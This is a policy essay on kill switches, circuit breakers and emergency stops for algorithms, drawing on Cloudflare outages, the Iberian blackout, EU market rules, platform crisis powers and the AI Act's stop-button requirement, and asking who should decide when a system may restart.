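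A third option, which avoids much of the choice, is for the software to keep using the last good file when it can't read a new one. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) sets out a plan to prevent similar outages, and a 2026 follow-up calls this method "fail stale." The software fails open or closed, depending on the product, only if no good file exists. A bot model a few hours old is probably almost as good as a new one, but prices that old could be worse than none because a trading program might treat them as current.

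### The kill switch that caused an outage

On 5 December 2025, a kill switch contributed to a second Cloudflare outage. *Cloudflare outage on December 5, 2025* (Cloudflare, 2025) reports that engineers were changing the network to protect customers from a newly disclosed security flaw. An internal testing tool could not handle the change, so they turned the tool off with a switch designed to disable faulty rules quickly.

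The switch skipped the test rules as intended, but nobody had ever used it on rules of this type, called "execute". Another part of the older software still needed a result from them and failed without one. The bug had been there for years. Sites carrying about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic returned errors for 25 minutes.

Engineers had used the switch successfully before and followed the standard procedure. But even ten fault-free uses would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 26%, and this use was unlike the earlier ones.

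The testing tool was not harming customers, so engineers did not need to turn it off everywhere within seconds and could have tried the switch on a few servers first. In a real emergency, such a trial would delay the stop. If an untested switch has a 1% chance of causing a $100 million outage, the expected cost of using it everywhere is $1 million. A one-minute trial is then worthwhile as long as the fault costs less than about $1 million per minute.

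Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), a comment from a reliability engineer, still strongly supports kill switches, because systems eventually behave unexpectedly and operators need a way to respond. Cloudflare had drawn a similar conclusion after the November outage and planned to add more kill switches.

### When many devices protect themselves

On 28 April 2025 mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power, and automatic disconnections helped spread the failure. Power plants disconnect from the grid when the voltage gets too high, to protect their equipment. Many also help hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the part of an alternating current that flows back and forth without doing useful work. When one of these plants disconnects, the voltage can therefore rise for the others.

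ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a summary of the official investigation by the association of European grid operators, reports that plants producing 355 megawatts disconnected at 12:32:57. Another 727 megawatts followed 19 seconds later, and 928 more a second after that. By 12:33:21 Spain had lost its alternating-current links to France and Morocco. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that more than 50 million people lost electricity.

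The investigation found several contributing causes. Voltage control was weak, and engineers had to connect some voltage-lowering equipment by hand. It also found that many protection settings broke requirements or did not suit the grid's needs. Spain allowed its main lines to run at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, which left little room between normal operation and disconnection. Enlit, an energy-industry outlet, reports that some plants measured voltage away from the point where they joined the grid, or disconnected instantly.

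The emergency plan then automatically cut off customers, which helps when a grid has too little power. It could not stop a failure caused by high voltage, and cutting off customers reduces the load on power lines, which tends to push voltage up.

Staggered thresholds can break such a chain. Suppose ten plants would disconnect at 440 kilovolts, and each disconnection raises the voltage by one kilovolt. Once one plant disconnects, the rest follow. If the thresholds are two kilovolts apart, the first disconnection raises the voltage to 441, and the next plant stays connected because its threshold is 442. The spread can't be very wide, since the last plant still has to disconnect before its equipment is damaged. Short, varied delays would also help if the voltage spike is brief.

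The same reasoning applies to trading bots with similar stop-loss thresholds. Only someone who sees the whole system, such as a grid operator or an exchange, is likely to notice that the thresholds are too close together. Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator, asked for a review of the disconnection settings after the blackout.

### Rehearsing the stop and the restart

A fallback that works for one unit may fail when every unit needs it at once, so a useful test has to include the worst case. Waymo's remote checks had worked during small outages, but that did not show whether they would work with thousands of junctions without working traffic lights. A company could simulate a citywide power cut with poor phone coverage and count the cars stuck after half an hour.

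Staff also need access to the controls during a failure. In both of Cloudflare's outages, security systems kept some employees from the tools they needed. Customers had a similar problem in November, because the login page for their settings relied on a Cloudflare product that had also failed. The company has since built backup access to 18 important services, and more than 200 employees practiced using it in a drill on 7 April 2026.

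Restarting can overload a system that has just recovered. After Cloudflare restored the bot file in November, a backlog of login attempts slowed its customer dashboard for most of an hour. Bringing users back in groups reduces this risk but extends the stop for the last groups.

Changes to safety systems need the same caution as any other change. Cloudflare had another outage on 20 February 2026, which its report traces to new software for removing customers' internet addresses from its network (Cloudflare, 2026). Engineers had written the software to replace a risky manual procedure, as part of the program to prevent outages.

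## Who decides when an algorithm must stop, and when it may restart?

The company that runs an algorithm usually decides when it must stop and when it may restart. Regulators approve the exact rule for some market halts and can order a stop in a few other cases, but the law mostly leaves triggers, thresholds and restarts to the company. The evidence supports letting companies stop their own systems, because they can act fastest, but there is much less support for letting them loosen a threshold, or restart after serious harm, without anyone else's agreement.

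| Arrangement | Who picks the trigger | Who sees the threshold | Who may override | Who restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public rule (US market-wide halt) | Exchanges, with the SEC's approval | Everyone | No trading firm | Exchanges, after a fixed time |
| Venue's own method within legal principles (EU circuit breakers) | The trading venue | The venue and its regulator; the public sees part | Venue staff | The venue |
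| Firm's own limit (cap on a trading program) | The firm or its clearing firm | Staff, and regulators who ask | Risk staff, though traders have often done it too | The firm, sometimes with its clearing firm's consent |
| Private discretion (Facebook's break-glass measures) | The platform | Platform staff | Executives | The platform |

The public rule's thresholds are set in advance, so nobody has to make a judgment on the day. Changing them takes a long time. A US exchange has to file a proposed change with the SEC, which invites comments and then approves or rejects it. Two years passed between the Flash Crash and the adoption of the present thresholds.

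### Europe's circuit breakers

In the EU, each trading venue sets its own thresholds for halting trading, using a method that must satisfy legal principles. After the energy crisis of 2022, lawmakers amended Article 48 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets. Venues must now be able to halt or limit trading in emergencies as well as after sharp price moves. If a venue lets disorderly trading continue, its national regulator must be able to step in. Most firms and platforms have no second decision-maker to act when they miss a stop.

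The details are in a draft standard called RTS 7a, which appears in ESMA's *Final Report On Systematic Internaliser notification (new ITS), on the volume cap* (2025). A venue that runs a central order book would have to:

1. Use trading halts or price collars, which reject trades outside a set price range.
2. Measure price moves against both a static reference, such as the previous day's close, and a dynamic one, such as the average price over the past five minutes. A venue can use only one if it convinces its regulator that one is enough.
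3. Write down how it calibrates its thresholds. The method has to consider each instrument's liquidity, volatility and price level, the venue's trading rules, relevant prices on the venue and elsewhere, and how often the breaker was triggered in previous years.
4. Base changes on statistical data where it has them, and review the method at least once a year.
5. Plan for cases in which staff must override the settings by hand, and keep records that justify its thresholds.

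Liquidity matters because one ordinary order can move a thinly traded share by 5%, while the same move in a heavily traded share suggests trouble. Price level also matters because prices move in fixed steps, so if a share trades at €0.10 and the smallest step is €0.005, a single step is a 5% move.

A dynamic band can move down with a steadily falling price, as it did in Wang and Saxena's simulation, and so miss a decline that a static limit 5% below the previous close would catch.

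The yearly review should help with outdated thresholds like Korea's, but it can be too slow for a turbulent market. Korea's surge in sidecars happened within a single year, so a review each January would have come too late for nearly all of them.

Some bond venues told ESMA that neither halts nor collars suited them, and some use warnings instead. Dealers often agree bond prices elsewhere, so a large price jump on the venue may be normal. ESMA changed the draft so that venues without a central order book or periodic auctions can use another mechanism if they persuade their regulator that it works better.

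#### Is the standard in force?

RTS 7a does not appear to be in force. ESMA sent it to the European Commission on 10 April 2025, and the Commission had three months to decide. In November 2025, a status table in *MiFIR and MiFID II review*, a briefing by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, still listed it at the stage of ESMA's final report.

The Commission does not seem to have shelved the circuit breaker standard. In October 2025 it postponed 115 financial rules it considered "non-essential" until at least October 2027, and the summary in CMS's *Commission letter on de-prioritisation of financial services level 2* does not list circuit breakers among them. The Commission has also adopted another standard from the same ESMA report, on caps for certain kinds of share trading. A&O Shearman's *Delegated Regulation on volume cap and transparency calculations published in OJ* (2026) reported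 its publication on 1 June 2026.

Until RTS 7a applies, venues must follow the older standard, RTS 7, and ESMA's guidelines. The amended Article 48 takes effect through national laws. EU countries had until 29 September 2025 to pass them, but CMS's *Second ESMA Public Statement on the Application of the MiFID II* points out that some countries miss such deadlines.

### Should thresholds be public?

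RTS 7a would make venues publish how their breakers work, what happens when one is triggered, which reference price they use and the minimum length of a halt. A venue that uses price collars would also have to publish the collars' limits. The required information does not include the threshold for a halt.

ESMA originally wanted venues to publish information every year on how their circuit breakers had been triggered. Several respondents objected that the public might misread detailed figures and lose confidence in the market. Some warned that the detail could help manipulators, and one feared that venues would loosen their thresholds to avoid looking bad. ESMA dropped the requirement. Venues would instead report to their regulator, on a form with an optional field for the main events that triggered breakers in the past year. A regulator that wanted an exact count would have to ask for the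 venue's records.

This compromise does little to prevent gaming. A manipulator needs today's threshold, and last year's count of halts reveals little about it. The count is much more useful for judging whether the threshold is sensible. Korea's debate about its sidecar depends on figures that anyone can check, and SEC staff could show that the 1997 halt came too early because both the threshold and the Dow's history were public.

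The more serious worry is that venues would loosen their thresholds, since this can reduce the number of halts without making the market safer. Regulators could watch for this by comparing a venue's number of halts with the size of the price moves it allowed.

Publishing the limits of a price collar is useful because traders need to know which prices the venue will accept. For throttling, however, ESMA's draft requires venues to publish their policy but not the number of orders per second at which they start to throttle a member.

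Keeping a threshold secret is easier to defend when people can profit by staying just below it. Suppose a platform holds any post that gets 100,000 interactions in 12 hours. A group that knows the number could upload the same video from ten accounts and keep each copy below it. But complete secrecy prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. Four years after Facebook's 2020 measures, researchers still could not establish the exact effects and timing of most of them. A platform could avoid both problems by publishing the kind of signal it uses and how often it acts, while giving the exact threshold only to its regulator.

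### Emergency powers over platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act gives the Commission two emergency powers over very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

Article 36 covers crises, meaning extraordinary circumstances that seriously threaten public security or public health. If a board of national regulators recommends it, the Commission can require a platform to assess whether its service is contributing to the threat and to take measures against any such contribution. The requirement can last up to three months, and the Commission can extend it by up to three more. The Commission decides that there is a crisis, but the platform chooses the measures, such as limiting its recommender or hiring more moderators.

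Article 70 lets the Commission order interim measures during an investigation when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to users and the evidence suggests, at first sight, that the platform has broken the law. This power is closer to a kill switch because the Commission can order a platform to suspend a specific feature.

#### TikTok Lite

In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain. This version of the app gave users points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends, and they could exchange the points for rewards such as Amazon vouchers. The European Commission was concerned that the program could be addictive, especially for children, and that TikTok had not assessed the risks before the launch.

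On 22 April the Commission opened an investigation and said it intended to suspend the rewards program across the EU. TikTok suspended the program itself two days later. On 5 August TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw the program from the EU permanently and not to launch another that would get around the commitment. The Commission never had to issue an interim order because the threat of one was enough.

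The company could stop the rewards program in two days because it was new and ran in two countries, and the app worked without it. TikTok's main feed is much harder to stop, since it is most of the app. The Commission opened its investigation of the feed's design in February 2024 and issued its first preliminary findings two years later, in February 2026, followed by more in November.

In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation of X that covered the chatbot Grok and X's move to a recommender based on Grok. The Commission said it could impose interim measures if X did not make meaningful changes.

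#### Ofcom's crisis protocol

Britain leaves more of the decision to platforms. Ofcom, the communications regulator, proposed in June 2025 that platforms prepare for sudden surges of illegal content. Ofcom's *Stopping illegal content going viral in a crisis* (2026) gives the example of the riots that online content fuelled after the 2024 murders in Southport.

Ofcom confirmed the proposal with small changes in *Crisis response protocol* (2026). It defines a crisis as an exceptional event that seriously endangers the public in the UK and is very likely to have caused, or resulted from, a surge in certain illegal content or content harmful to children. The protocol works as follows:

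1. The platform chooses its own warning signs, such as a rise in complaints, news reports or information from the police, and monitors them regularly.
2. The platform decides whether a crisis is under way or likely.
3. If it is, the platform deploys a crisis team and its planned measures as soon as reasonably practicable. Large platforms also open a direct channel for the police.
4. When the crisis ends, or after 90 days if that comes sooner, the platform reviews its response and records its key decisions.

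The platform does not have to publish the review, but Ofcom can ask to see it. Ministers can direct Ofcom to order a platform to state publicly what it is doing about a threat. The platform should consider such an order when judging whether there is a crisis, but the order does not automatically trigger the protocol.

The measures apply to large platforms with a medium risk of relevant harms, such as terrorism, hate or threats, and to platforms of any size with a high risk. They are recommendations in a code of practice. Platforms that follow them count as complying with the related legal duties, and others can try to comply in a different way.

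Ofcom's protocol leaves much to the platform's discretion. Facebook withdrew many of its election measures in December 2020 because its chosen signals had fallen, and a platform following the protocol could do the same. The 90-day limit could also expire at a bad time. If it had applied to the virality circuit breaker that Facebook launched on 9 October 2020, it would have run out on 7 January 2021, the day after the attack on the Capitol. The main benefit of the protocol in Facebook's case would have been a written record that a regulator could demand.

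Several organizations wanted Ofcom to include misinformation and public health emergencies in the protocol. Ofcom refused because the law limits its codes to illegal content and content harmful to children. Many false claims about a stolen election would therefore fall outside the protocol, even if they were drawing people into groups that later turned violent.

Ofcom's examples of crisis measures include adding moderators, updating moderators' guidance and searching trending posts for illegal content. They don't include pausing or damping the recommender, though a platform could choose to do so. A separate proposal from June 2025 would keep content that shows signs of being illegal out of recommendations until someone has reviewed it. In June 2026, Ofcom expected to publish decisions on most of its remaining proposals that autumn.

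Ofcom accepted that platforms may make more moderation errors when they act quickly in a crisis, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The crisis measures take effect only after a parliamentary process.

### Which algorithms has the law already selected?

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the best-known legal requirement for a stop button, the person overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. Article 14 does not require a trigger signal or a threshold, so a system can comply without any automatic stop. A stop button at Knight Capital would likewise have depended on somebody deciding to press it.

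Article 26 comes closer to a harm-triggered rule. An organization using a high-risk system must suspend its use and inform the supplier and the authorities if it has reason to think that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.

The act, as passed in 2024, defines two groups of high-risk systems. One covers listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and the safety of energy and water supplies. The other covers AI in products that already need an outside safety check, such as many medical devices. The table applies these categories to several narrow algorithms.

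| Algorithm | Does Article 14 apply? |
|---|---|
| Social media recommender | Generally no |
| Program that targets job advertisements | Yes |
| Trading program | No; financial rules require a kill switch instead |
| Program that scores people's credit | Yes, except for detecting fraud |
| AI safety component in a power or water network | Yes |
| Controller that saves energy in a hotel | Generally no |

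The European Parliament voted in 2023 to add the recommenders of very large platforms to the AI Act's list of high-risk systems, but the final act left them out. The Digital Services Act requires these platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that works without profiling users, meaning without using personal data about their behavior or interests. Users can therefore leave the personalized feed, but only if they recognize the problem.

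The act's coverage of industrial systems is less clear. Its preamble describes safety components in infrastructure as systems that protect people or equipment but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function, such as water-pressure monitors. On that reading, the act covers a learned safety monitor more clearly than the learned controller that runs the equipment.

These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

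The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) is broader but voluntary. NIST asks organizations to have ways to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems whose performance or results are inconsistent with their intended use, and to make clear who is responsible for doing so. This could apply to any of the algorithms in the table. The part about responsibility would have helped Knight, which had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect its router.

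NIST's trigger is a departure from intended use, but an algorithm can do harm while working as intended. A recommender built to increase viewing time would serve its purpose by keeping a teenager watching until three in the morning.

### Operators or regulators?

Operators have a stronger claim than regulators to make the first decision to stop an algorithm, because when harm happens quickly there is no time to consult anyone. No regulator could have studied Knight's problem and issued an order quickly enough to prevent much of the loss.

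Operators also know which readings are normal, but each stop costs them money, and their record on overrides is poor. Citigroup left a loosened price threshold in place for two years, and operators at Kuraray continued a startup with an interlock disabled. Both overrides were made for an understandable reason but stayed in place after that reason had gone.

Time limits would help. If Citigroup's higher threshold had expired every 30 days, somebody would have had to renew it more than 20 times. ESMA's draft has a similar safeguard for venues' limits on order size. A trading firm can ask to exceed a limit, but the venue can grant permission only temporarily, for specific orders and in exceptional circumstances.

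Regulators sometimes act within days. China's regulator suspended its market-wide halt rule within four days of the rule's first use. California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways five days after the second of two incidents in November 2026. Both regulators acted quickly because the harm was sudden and public. Regulators are much slower when they have to get data from a company and prove a gradual harm, as in the investigation of TikTok's feed.

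Public rules also become outdated, as the old point-based US thresholds and Korea's 5% trigger did. A regulator's approval did not prevent the US mistake, but publishing the rules made it easy to see.

#### Authority to restart

The case for outside control is stronger for restarts than for stops, because there is usually more time to decide and the operator's incentives are worse. Suppose a firm has repaired a faulty program and can either restart it now or spend one more day on tests that would reveal any remaining fault. The extra day would cost the firm $50,000. If the fault returned, it would do $5 million of harm, of which $200,000 would fall on the firm.

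The firm would save money by restarting now if the chance of another failure were below 25% ($50,000 divided by $200,000). Counting the costs to everyone affected, restarting now would be worthwhile only if that chance were below 1%. A firm that was 90% sure of its repair would therefore restart, even though the extra day of testing would be well worth its cost.

Waymo, for example, resumed its freeway service too early. The company made that decision on its own, and its fix failed within months. Under the DMV's ban, Waymo can no longer decide alone when to resume in California.

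An outside party other than a regulator can decide whether an algorithm may restart. Under the NYSE credit limit, a trading firm may need its clearing firm's consent before it can trade again. The clearing firm understands trading and can answer quickly. It also has reason to refuse a careless restart, because it may have to cover losses the trading firm can't pay. A platform's users have no comparable party to represent them, so a regulator matters more there.

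Requiring outside consent to restart works badly when staying stopped is dangerous. An insulin pump can't wait for a doctor's approval, so it resumes by itself after two hours. Even where waiting is safe, the power to stop can be shared more widely than the power to restart. ESMA's draft lets a venue suspend a trading firm on its own initiative or at the request of the firm, its clearing firm, the regulator or, in some cases, the clearing house. It sets no matching rule on who must agree before the firm returns.
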